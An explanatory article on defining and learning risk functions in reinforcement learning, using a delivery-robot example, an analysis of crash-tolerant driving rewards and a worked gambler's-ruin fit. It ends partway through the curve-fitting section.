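# Learning a risk function from trajectories for a domain expert to inspect and refine

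## What a risk function is and where it enters planning and learning

In planning and machine learning, a risk function is a rule that assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole plan according to how dangerous it is. A system that chooses actions for the highest expected reward can use this number to avoid options that have a high average reward but occasionally end badly. Writing the rule by hand is difficult, so several methods fit it to records of how machines or people behaved, and a domain expert then reads and corrects the result. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, coined the term "risk shaping" for fitting the function to the problem, by analogy with reward shaping, which adjusts a reward function so that an algorithm performs better.

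The term "risk function" has at least three meanings in the literature, and risk functions defined in these different ways can differ even in which of two plans they rate as more dangerous. If an expert corrects a function under one meaning and the engineers use it under another, the corrections may well make it worse.

### The decision problem

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a shop. The shortest route goes down a steep ramp, and a longer one goes through a gated yard and along a busy pavement.

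The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a distribution over starting states. For the robot, a state might record its position, whether it is upright and whether the gate is open. An action is a move, and the reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for every minute on the road. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

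A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Each run under a policy produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Many formulations discount it, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1, but the robot's runs are short, so a plain sum is enough. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

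Suppose that on the ramp route the robot arrives after four minutes in 98% of runs, for a return of 6. In the other 2% it tips over after two minutes and the run ends, for a return of −2. The value of this route is 5.84. On the long route the robot never tips. It takes six minutes if the gate is open and ten if it is shut, for a return of 4 or 0. The gate is equally likely to be open or shut, so the value of this route is 2.

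If value is the only criterion, a planner, which computes a policy from known probabilities, will choose the ramp. So will reinforcement learning, which learns a policy by trial and error or from data when the probabilities are unknown. The value is the average return over runs, so a rare bad run barely changes it. A risk function is therefore used alongside the value, either as a limit that a policy must respect or as a penalty on policies that exceed that limit.

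### Risk as deviation of the return

Di Castro and colleagues define the risk of a state *x* as

R(x) = E[ f(B − J(x)) ],

where B is the return of a run that starts in *x*, J(x) is the value, and *f* is a function that somebody has to choose or fit. If *f* is the square, R(x) is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean. On the long route the returns 4 and 0 both lie 2 away from their mean of 2, so the variance is 4. On the ramp route it is about 1.25. By this measure the long route is more than three times as risky as the ramp.

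Variance counts better-than-expected returns as risk, a drawback that Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) point out for portfolio choice in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*. Setting *f* to zero whenever the return is above its mean fixes this. For the robot, the figures become 2 and 1.23, and their order stays the same. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer variance when they want a single interpretable parameter, because it connects directly to the engineering notion of process variability.

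Variance is a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number. Another common one is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh illustrate it with an uninsured car worth $10,000. In a given period, the car has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing the full $10,000. The worst 5% of cases consists of the major accidents and a 4.5% slice of the minor ones, so the CVaR is a loss of $3,250. If the major accident costs $1 million instead, the CVaR is a loss of $102,250. The 5% quantile, known as value at risk, is a loss of $2,500 in both cases, because it marks only where the worst 5% begins and doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond that point.

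Applied to trajectories, CVaR is the mean return over the worst fraction of runs. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that it equals the ordinary expectation at a fraction of 1 and the worst case at 0. For the robot, the choice of fraction determines which route looks safer. Over the worst 5% of runs, the average return is 2.8 on the ramp and 0 on the long route, so the ramp looks safer. Over the worst 1%, the average is −2 on the ramp and still 0 on the long route, so the ramp looks more dangerous. The order changes at a fraction of about 2.7%, and the robot's logs provide no basis for choosing 5% or 1%.

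### Risk as the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005), define the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that a run from that state ends in an error state, where the harm has happened and the run stops. They deliberately leave the spread of the return out of this definition. The user sets a threshold for the probability, and the agent seeks the highest value it can get while keeping the risk below that threshold. For the robot, the error state is lying on its side. The ramp route has a risk of 2% and the long route a risk of zero, so the ramp is riskier by this measure, although the long route has the higher variance.

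Rewriting the reward to penalise tipping over makes the return reflect the fall, but an agent that maximises value may still take the ramp. With a penalty of 100, the variance on the ramp rises to about 229, but the ramp route's value is still 3.84, compared with 2 for the alternative, and the agent will keep using the ramp until the penalty passes 192. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer who sets the penalty does not know what probability of failure will result. Somebody who wants falls in at most 1% of runs would have to find the right penalty by experiment, and find it again whenever delivery times changed. They also think it inappropriate to put some harms on the same scale as output. In their example of a chemical plant, the return is the yield, and an explosion may kill people.

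Their own experiment is a clearer example than the robot. The task was to control the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward depended only on how close the outflow stayed to a target of 0.8, and failure meant that the tank level left its permitted band. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the best possible return in every run, with zero variance, whatever happens to the tank level. When they ran an existing algorithm that adjusts for variability of the return, changing its risk-aversion setting did not change the policy it learned. No function of the return could have helped, because the return did not depend on whether the level stayed within its band.

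The tank problem also shows that estimating risk depends on what the state records. A controller whose only input is the clock has no record of having kept the outlet shut, so it cannot detect that an overflow has become more likely. Adding its past actions to the state fixes this.

Unlike a check on the present state, a failure probability measures how likely the system is to fail later. A robot that has just rolled onto an icy ramp is still upright but may soon fall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, warns more generally that satisfying a constraint now does not guarantee safety later.

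### Risk as a cost with a budget

The most popular formulation in safe reinforcement learning scores each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a cost function, separate from the reward, that assigns every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold that the expected sum of these numbers may not exceed. Suppose the robot's operator assigns a cost of 1 to each minute within a metre of a pedestrian and sets the threshold at an average of 2 per run. The ramp route passes people only in its first minute, so its cost is 1. The long route has three such minutes, so its cost is 3, which exceeds the threshold.

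| | Ramp route | Long route | Riskier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return | 1.25 | 4 | Long |
| Mean return in the worst 5% of runs | 2.8 | 0 | Long |
| Mean return in the worst 1% of runs | −2 | 0 | Ramp |
| Probability of tipping over | 2% | 0% | Ramp |
| Expected minutes close to pedestrians | 1 | 3 | Long |

If the operator had penalized minutes spent on slopes steeper than ten degrees, the result in the last row would have been the opposite. A cost function can penalize whatever its author chooses, so readers can infer very little from the word "cost" alone.

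Geibel and Wysotzki show that the probability of reaching an error state equals an expected sum of costs, if the cost is 1 on reaching an error state and 0 otherwise. The equality depends on the run ending there. If an agent can enter an unsafe state, stay in it and leave again, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of ever being unsafe, and often much larger. The two measures can also rank policies differently. For example, a robot might scrape along a wall for twenty minutes in 1% of runs under one policy, and for one minute in 10% of runs under another. The first policy has the higher expected scraping time, 0.2 minutes against 0.1, but the lower probability of scraping. Because the expected count is never smaller than the probability, Wachi and colleagues point out that a limit on the count can serve as a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability.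 It rules out every policy that is too likely to fail, but may also rule out good ones. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which trains controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, extends its method to cover both kinds of limit because the two are not equivalent.

An average budget has its own blind spot. A robot that spends forty minutes among pedestrians in one run out of twenty, and none in the rest, meets a budget of 2 exactly. Some of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues list are stricter and require the limit to hold in every run, or at every step. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a middle course and applies CVaR to the accumulated cost, so that the limit falls on the average over the most costly runs. (With costs the bad tail is the upper one, with returns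 the lower, and papers differ in their sign conventions accordingly.)

### How the meaning varies by domain

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk. It identified 178 separate risk factors, meaning dangerous or undesirable features of an environment, and sorted them by field. The factors in engineering were mostly hazardous states, states that end the task, and constraints. Those in economics were almost entirely random transitions, such as price movements. Medicine had only two factors, both related to the variance of the reward over time. Of the 72 papers, 58 reported experiments in a single domain.

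They also separate the features of a risk that can be derived from the Markov decision process, such as how often a bad transition occurs and whether its effect is delayed, from three that cannot: what causes the harm, who or what suffers it, and how severe it is. Those three depend on the world outside the model. The existing papers mostly consider harm to the agent itself, which was the main victim in 148 of the 178 factors, while another person, robot or agent was the main victim in only 10.

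### The domain expert and the order of work

The domain expert can fill in that missing part. This is a clinician where the policy sets drug doses, a process engineer where it runs a chemical plant, or a safety driver where it steers a car. The expert can say which states count as failure, how much risk is tolerable for a given gain, and when a failure is more serious. For example, a toppled robot that is only a nuisance at night is a danger when the school next door lets out. Di Castro and colleagues also mention, but did not test, replacing the estimated value J(x) with a fixed reference level for the return, taken from the expert's prior information.

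The expert may also know about rare events that are missing from the data. If the robot tips over in 2% of its ramp runs, a log of 100 such runs has a 13% chance of containing no tip-overs. For an accident that happens once in a thousand runs, the chance is 90%. But a long log is probably a better guide than anyone's memory to how often common mishaps occur, so an expert's corrections to those rates deserve more suspicion.

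With the robot as the example, the work runs in this order:

1. **Choose the meaning of risk.** The operator decides whether the number will describe shortfalls in the return, the chance of tipping over, or time spent close to people. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues offer a list of questions for this stage, among them which situations the agent should avoid at all costs and whether its sensors and motors are precise. They concede that a sound method for drawing up such a profile does not exist yet.
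2. **Collect trajectories.** These may come from past deliveries, from a simulator or from people steering the robot by hand. Runs that went wrong are the valuable ones.
3. **Fit the function** to the trajectories.
4. **Show it to the expert** in a form that person can read, for instance a map of the site shaded by risk.
5. **Correct it.** The site manager may notice that the map gives the ramp the same shade in dry weather and in frost.
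6. **Use it** in the planner or the learning algorithm. Di Castro and colleagues kept fitting and use apart, as two separate procedures, and left combining them to future work.
7. **Check it again.** A robot that now avoids the ramp will spend its time in the yard, where the old logs hold few runs and the fitted numbers are least reliable. New trajectories from the yard go back into the third step, and sometimes they send the operator back to the first.

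## Why risk is harder to specify than reward, and how far that is true

Di Castro and colleagues end their 2019 paper by remarking that risk is "more difficult to understand (and design) than the reward", but they give no argument or experiment to support this. Whether they are right matters in practice because a domain expert has limited time. If risk is harder to specify, the expert should spend most of that time on the risk function; otherwise, the reward needs just as much checking.

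### Reasons to believe it

A designer can check a reward one run at a time. The operator of the delivery robot can watch a parcel arrive after four minutes, see a score of 6, and judge whether that looks right beside the ten-minute run that scored 0. No single run shows whether a 2% chance of tipping over is acceptable, because the robot either falls or doesn't, and the 2% appears only over many runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that people struggle to score whole drives consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two drives was better. However, comparing two finished drives doesn't give the probability of any outcome.

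A risk function also involves more decisions. In the formulation of Di Castro and colleagues, the designer chooses both the function *f* and a threshold D that the risk may not exceed. If risk means the chance of going bankrupt, the designer also chooses a look-ahead, the number of steps within which a bankruptcy counts. These choices interact. A threshold of 0.1 on the size of a shortfall corresponds to about 0.32 if *f* is the square root of the shortfall, and to 0.01 if *f* is its square. Someone who changes *f* but not D has therefore changed the limit without noticing. The look-ahead matters as much, because a site manager could accept a 2% chance of a fall in each run but refuse the near-certainty of a fall within a few hundred runs.

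Mistakes in specifying risk also take longer to notice. If the robot earns too little for a delivery, it will dawdle or stay in the depot, and the designer will see this the same afternoon. But if the penalty for a fall is ten times too small, the designer may not notice for months, because rare failures take many runs to appear.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method for learning safety limits from data, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) also argue that it is often easy to encode what an agent should do but hard to express mathematically what it should not do. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shorter of two routes crosses a bridge with a lion on it. The simulator does not include the lion, so the agent learns to take that bridge, whereas a person who knows about the lion takes the longer route. Similarly, a human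 driver told to "get there fast" takes traffic rules and the safety of passers-by into account without being reminded, but a learning algorithm does not.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, make a similar argument about self-driving cars. They say travel time is easy to define as a reward, but a cost function has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe. Both groups offer their reasons for the 2019 claim while introducing methods meant to solve the problem, and neither tests them.

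### Driving rewards that favour a crash

There is evidence in the rewards that researchers have actually written. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, which mostly meant writing to the authors, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. For nine of the ten they could estimate the total reward of three imagined drives. In the first the car stays parked. In the second it drives well and crashes halfway. In the third it completes the trip. (In the tenth paper's task a collision appeared to be impossible.)

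The study assumed that anybody would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions and bends in a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |
| Turning at a junction | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Town driving, the CARLA simulator's original reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
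| Town driving, learned partly by imitation | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town driving at a prescribed speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

The scales differ, so values can only be compared within a row. Most of the seven reward functions give points for speed or distance at every step and subtract few for a collision. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, a metre of progress earns 1 point and total damage to the car loses 0.00002. The racing game endangers nobody, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

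The first two rows have the right order, but that is a low bar. Every car that sets out might crash, so what matters is how often it may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Let G be the total reward of a drive, and suppose that a car completes its trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

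Knox and colleagues call this value of *p* the indifference point. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle)).

The right-hand side is what a crash loses, compared with staying parked, divided by what a completed trip gains. The left-hand side is the number of completed trips per crash. Since each crash comes halfway through a trip, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

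With a seemingly severe reward of 0 for staying parked, +10 for a completed trip and −90 for a crash, the agent breaks even when p/(1 − p) = 90/10 = 9, so *p*, the probability of completing a trip, is 0.9. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the car covers 9.5 trip lengths, or 95 km, per collision. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore keep driving as long as it crashes less often than once every 95 km. For a limit of one collision per million kilometres, the car would have to complete 99,999.5 trips per crash, and the crash would have to score about −1,000,000. The required penalty is very nearly proportional to the distance per crash, so a penalty that is a hundred times too small permits about a hundred times too many crashes.

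Applied to the junction turn, which is about 20 m long, the formula gives *p* = 0.835 and 0.11 km per collision. For the crowded junctions, where a trip is 40 m, it gives *p* = 0.962 and 1.02 km. (The paper prints −515.71 as the crash score there, which does not fit its own result. The reward formula it quotes comes to about −2,342, and that does.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 to 17, the age group that crashes most per kilometre, and multiplied them by 37 to represent a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Under all nine rewards, driving scores higher than parking at this crash rate. Under the most cautious reward, the one for the crowded junctions, driving still scores higher at about 2,000 times that rate.

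The comparison with human drivers is rough. The car in the crowded junctions averages less than 5 km/h, and police records surely miss most bumps at that speed. Knox and colleagues also had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they left out the discounting that nearly all the papers use in training. But a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error. For seven of the nine rewards, no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice.

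The formula also shows how easily a designer can change the tolerated risk by accident. In the crowded-junction task, a parked car loses 0.1 points per time step until a two-minute limit, which gives the −120. With a four-minute limit, the parked car would score −240, and the tolerated distance per collision would drop from 1.02 km to 0.42 km. This would more than double the acceptable crash rate, but an engineer would be unlikely to think of extending the time limit as a safety decision.

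Researchers arrived at such numbers partly because a collision penalty affects training as well as the final ranking of policies. Early in training, a policy drives so badly that under a heavy penalty it scores better by staying off the road, and it may stop moving altogether. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This process can produce a penalty that suits the training algorithm without anyone checking what crash rate it implies. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it, as the driving improves, to the value that reflects real tolerance for crashes.

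All this supports the 2019 claim only in part, since it was a reward that these researchers got wrong. The same paper also describes many problems unrelated to rare harm. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Even progress towards the destination is hard to reward well. If the reward is the proportion of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though the researchers would much rather use the second. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no standard that defines safety in a form usable in a driving reward, but they found no usable standard for progress or comfort either. At least in driving,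 specifying "do this" is harder than Anwar and Chirra suppose.

### Whether a correct reward already contains the risk

An economist might object that reward and risk were never two separate things to design. Expected utility theory starts from a person's preferences among gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate its four conditions for reinforcement learning:

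- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

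If preferences meet these conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities then capture the person's whole attitude to risk. Somebody who won't accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall to gain 10 points has a utility for falling of less than about −10,000. On this view, the seven driving rewards are wrong, and a separate risk function only compensates for a badly chosen utility.

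This is right, but it does not make the work easier. Utilities get their meaning from choices between gambles, so setting the number for a fall requires deciding what chance of falling is acceptable, which is the original question about risk. Knox and colleagues see expressing everything in money as a partial way round this, because governments already publish prices for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a completed trip is worth $10, a reward on this scale breaks even at one death in about 1.16 million trips. The price still comes from a judgement about risk, although the designer no longer has to make it.

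Risk is also hard to specify for a mathematical reason. The theory attaches utilities to whole trajectories, but reinforcement learning normally uses a Markovian reward, which is given at each step and depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what such rewards can express. Suppose a user wants an agent to choose a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. Economists would model this caution with a utility that flattens out as the total grows, such as its square root, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

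Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can do this in general. If two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is merely the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted:

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0.

Multiplying and shifting never changes which gamble has the higher expected value, so the agent is as willing to gamble as before. A Markovian reward therefore cannot reproduce the exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utilities that economists commonly use for risk aversion. When utility flattens as points accumulate, the value of 5 more points depends on how many the agent already has, which a Markovian reward does not record.

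Skalse and Abate state the limits of this result. They do not know whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, though in practice the factor is nearly always above 0.5. The theorem also covers every conceivable trajectory, while a real environment allows only some. If each final state can be reached by only one path, the final state determines the whole history, and a reward given at the end can match any utility. But writing that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward will not transfer to a different environment.

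The other solution is to give the agent memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its objective is the mean of the total minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the multiple is above 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. The designer can solve this by adding the first reward to the state. The same method works for the square-root utility. The designer records the running total and, at each step, gives a reward equal to the increase in utility. An agent with 4 points that collects 5 more then receives √9 − √4 = 1, and an agent with no points receives √5 ≈ 2.24 for the same 5.

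The economist's objection therefore holds in principle. In practice, a designer who wants the right attitude to risk must enlarge the state and write a reward that depends on the past, neither of which is necessary if the only goal is a high average return.

### Limits that no penalty can express

Many operators want a cap on the rate of falls, the kind of constraint Geibel and Wysotzki use, rather than a trade-off. Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivial cases, no Markovian reward ranks policies the way such a rule does.

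Suppose the delivery robot may fall in at most 1% of runs. The best policy is then to take the ramp, which has a 2% risk of a fall, in a randomly chosen half of the runs and the long route in the rest, for a value of 3.92. A penalty for falls can't single out this policy. If the penalty is below 192, the robot scores best by always taking the ramp, and if it is above 192, by always taking the long route. At exactly 192, every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

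A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the limit itself is the problem, because it leads to odd preferences. Suppose the robot may spend an average of at most 2 minutes per day near pedestrians. A route through the market earns 8 points a day and spends 3 minutes near pedestrians, while a back lane earns 5 points and spends 1 minute. The market route breaks the limit, so the operator must choose the lane. Now suppose that a coin toss keeps the robot in the depot on half of all days, where it earns nothing and meets nobody. The market plan now averages 4 points and 1.5 minutes, and the lane plan averages 2.5 points and 0.5 minutes. Both meet the limit, so the operator must choose the market, which earns more. The coin toss has reversed the choice even though it is unrelated to either route, which violates the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected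 cost can also violate continuity.

It is debatable whether this counts against the limit or the condition. Either way, an operator with a legal cap on accidents will need something besides a single reward to express that cap.

Some safety instructions concern what could happen, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate give as examples the instructions to always be able to return to the start and to avoid states from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable. They prove that for any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the instruction, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the instruction is trivial. A designer would have to list the dangerous positions for each new site. That is a serious drawback for a robot trained in a simulator, where a ramp may be slightly less slippery than the real one.

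All of these impossibility results depend on a strict definition of the task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly. A reward that only makes one chosen policy optimal always exists if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter definition because training seldom finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. This seems the right choice for risk, because no deployed driver is perfect and the reward has to distinguish a slightly dangerous driver from a very dangerous one.

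### Penalties that depend on the whole environment

Even where a penalty can do the job, its proper size may have little to do with the harm. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, asked how large the penalty for an unsafe final state must be if the optimal policy is to have the lowest possible probability of ending there. Their answer is that the reward for that state must lie below

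(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability,

or below R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. The diameter is the longest expected time that any policy which eventually finishes takes to do so. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in their deterministic example and falls towards 0 as chance takes over.

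In that example, the unsafe state is one step away, the goal is two steps away, and each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. The penalty for entering the unsafe state must be larger than 2, or the agent will enter it to end the run early. As controllability approaches 0, the required penalty grows without bound, although the harm stays the same.

The penalty for failure must also grow with the delay between a mistake and its consequences, because discounting gives later harm less weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a deterministic world in which an agent that fails receives a penalty of C at every step from then on. C must be large enough that the best return after an unsafe action (the maximum reward until failure, then −C) is lower than the worst return after a safe one (the minimum reward forever). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount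 factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 151 if it can take 500.

An expected-utility theorist would not see this as a problem. If roadworks add two minutes to the robot's long route, its value drops from 2 to 0, and the penalty needed to keep the robot off the ramp rises from 192 to 292. But if 192 really was the harm of a fall, the robot *should* now use the ramp, because the detour takes longer. The penalty has to vary in *ROSARL* because *ROSARL* aims for the lowest possible chance of failure, however much reward is lost, and few operators want that. The difficulty remains for anyone who must turn a fixed failure rate into a penalty, but it largely goes away for someone who knows how bad the failure is.

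Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't require the designer to choose a penalty. The agent estimates the penalty from its own value estimates as it learns, and a person only has to mark the unsafe states. They prefer this to a separate cost function, which they think can be as hard to specify as a reward.

### Writing a limit instead of a weight

The most direct challenge to the 2019 claim is that some people find limits easier to write than rewards. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, the character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time.

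They first tried to get this behaviour by adding penalties to the reward. For each requirement they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a fresh agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and several were also good at reaching the goal. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that complied and performed well. With three, none of 343 did. They recommend instead that the designer state the desired rates directly and let the algorithm adjust the weights during training.

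The result supports Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to penalties. A site manager can agree or disagree with a limit of "at most 1% of runs", but not with a penalty of 192. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly object that, in driving, a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other reward terms.

But the experiment measures the number of training runs, which gives little evidence of how well people specify anything. Roy and colleagues took the 90% and the 99% as given. Seven weights per requirement make a coarse grid, so good combinations may lie between the points. The unwanted behaviours were also common, appearing many times in every batch of data. A limit of one collision per million kilometres is just as easy to write, but checking whether a car meets it is far harder.

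Roy and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds can be hard to set by intuition. In one earlier project, researchers had to train an agent without limits first to learn what range of costs was normal. Roy and colleagues instead count only events that either happen or don't, so that every threshold is a frequency between 0 and 1. This works well if somebody can list the events, as in a game, where the designer placed the lava and knows where it is. Chirra and colleagues, writing about traffic, assume instead that the threshold is known but that nobody can write down everything that should count towards it. Both groups may be right about their own domains.

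### What people find harder

No published study seems to have tested directly whether risk is harder to specify than reward, by asking some people to write rewards and others to write risk limits for the same task and comparing the results. The closest user studies compare ways of designing or choosing rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants designed rewards for grid navigation, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions, with different kinds of help, to satisfy someone else's preferences.

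The third study would be the easiest to adapt. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks, and the experimenters scored the resulting behaviour on seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the track. The experimenters deliberately kept these tests out of the rewards, although they could have added them as hard constraints. If a second group of experts had written limits on the same seven violations, the study would have provided the missing comparison, at least for harms common enough to count in a short simulation.

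The general claim that risk is harder to specify than reward remains an opinion until somebody runs the test. There is good support for the narrower claim that designers are bad at choosing the size of a penalty for a rare and serious harm, and usually can't tell from the number that they have chosen badly. The indifference formula helps because an engineer can use it to convert a penalty into kilometres per collision, or deliveries per fall, and ask the expert about that figure. The site manager will certainly have an opinion on a crash every 95 km, even with none on a penalty of −90.

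## Fitting a risk curve to simulated outcomes

A designer can simulate a task many times and fit the risk function to the results instead of choosing a penalty by hand. Di Castro and colleagues tried this on a gambling problem simple enough to calculate the true risk. They kept their definition of risk, R(x) = E[ f(B − J(x)) ], where the curve *f* scores how far each run's return B lies from its expected value J(x). Most earlier work assumed a shape for *f*, such as the square, without knowing whether it suited the problem.

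### The gambling problem

A gambler has *m* dollars and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. The game ends when the money runs out, because the gambler cannot borrow. The harm is bankruptcy, so the true risk of having *m* dollars is p_k(m), the probability of going bankrupt within the next *k* bets. The fit has five steps:

1. Choose the look-ahead *k* and work out p_k(m) for each starting fortune.
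2. Estimate J(m), the expected winnings from each fortune, by simulating many runs and averaging them.
3. Record the deviation B − J(m) of each simulated run.
4. Plot each run as a dot, with its deviation on the horizontal axis and the p_k(m) of its starting fortune on the vertical axis.
5. Fit a curve to the dots. This curve is *f*.

For the last step, Di Castro and colleagues chose the formula 1/(1 + b(x − c)²), where *x* now stands for the deviation. Its curve is a single bump that peaks at 1 when *x* = *c* and falls away on both sides, more steeply if *b* is large. An expert can read the curve with little mathematics, since *c* is the deviation with the highest risk and *b* sets how narrow the dangerous range is.

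The researchers write that the procedure lets a domain expert understand risk functions and then approximate them, but no expert took part in the study. They chose the bump formula by hand, as well as the other curves they used in later grid-world experiments.

The fourth step also requires the true risk of each state before the fitting starts. That risk is easy to calculate for a coin-tossing game, but for the delivery robot someone would first have to estimate it from recorded falls.

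### A small case worked by hand

A version with four bets and starting fortunes of $1 to $5 is small enough to check in full. The calculations below are an illustration and do not come from the 2019 paper.

Four tosses have 16 equally likely sequences. With $2, the gambler goes bankrupt in six of them: the four that begin with two losses, plus win-lose-lose-lose and lose-win-lose-lose. So the probability of bankruptcy is 6/16, or 0.375. With $5, the probability is 0, because even four losses leave $1.

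| Starting fortune | Chance of bankruptcy within four bets | Variance of the winnings | Average loss in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.625 | 2.375 | $1 |
| $2 | 0.375 | 3.5 | $2 |
| $3 | 0.125 | 3.875 | $3 |
| $4 | 0.0625 | 4 | $3.25 |
| $5 | 0 | 4 | $3.25 |

Both standard measures rank the fortunes in reverse order of risk, apart from a tie between the two richest gamblers. A gambler with one dollar can lose only that dollar, so bankruptcy itself keeps the losses small and the variance low. Di Castro and colleagues also point out that, in their version, the variance is low near bankruptcy and highest for fortunes above *k*, where the risk is zero.

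To carry out the fit, suppose that the five fortunes are equally common in the simulation. The game is fair, so the expected winnings are zero from every fortune and the deviation is simply the amount won or lost. Averaging the true risk over all runs with the same deviation gives:

| Deviation | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of bankruptcy | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

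There is a clear bump at −1. Four completed bets always give an even total, so the only way to finish exactly one dollar down is to start with one dollar and lose it.

A least-squares curve that could take any shape would pass through these seven averages. The two-parameter formula fits them less closely because it must reach a height of 1 somewhere. Its best fit has *b* at about 7.5 and *c* at about −0.7, which puts the peak in a gap between possible results. The fitted curve is close to the average at −1 but drops to 0.02 at a gain of 2, where the average is 0.22.

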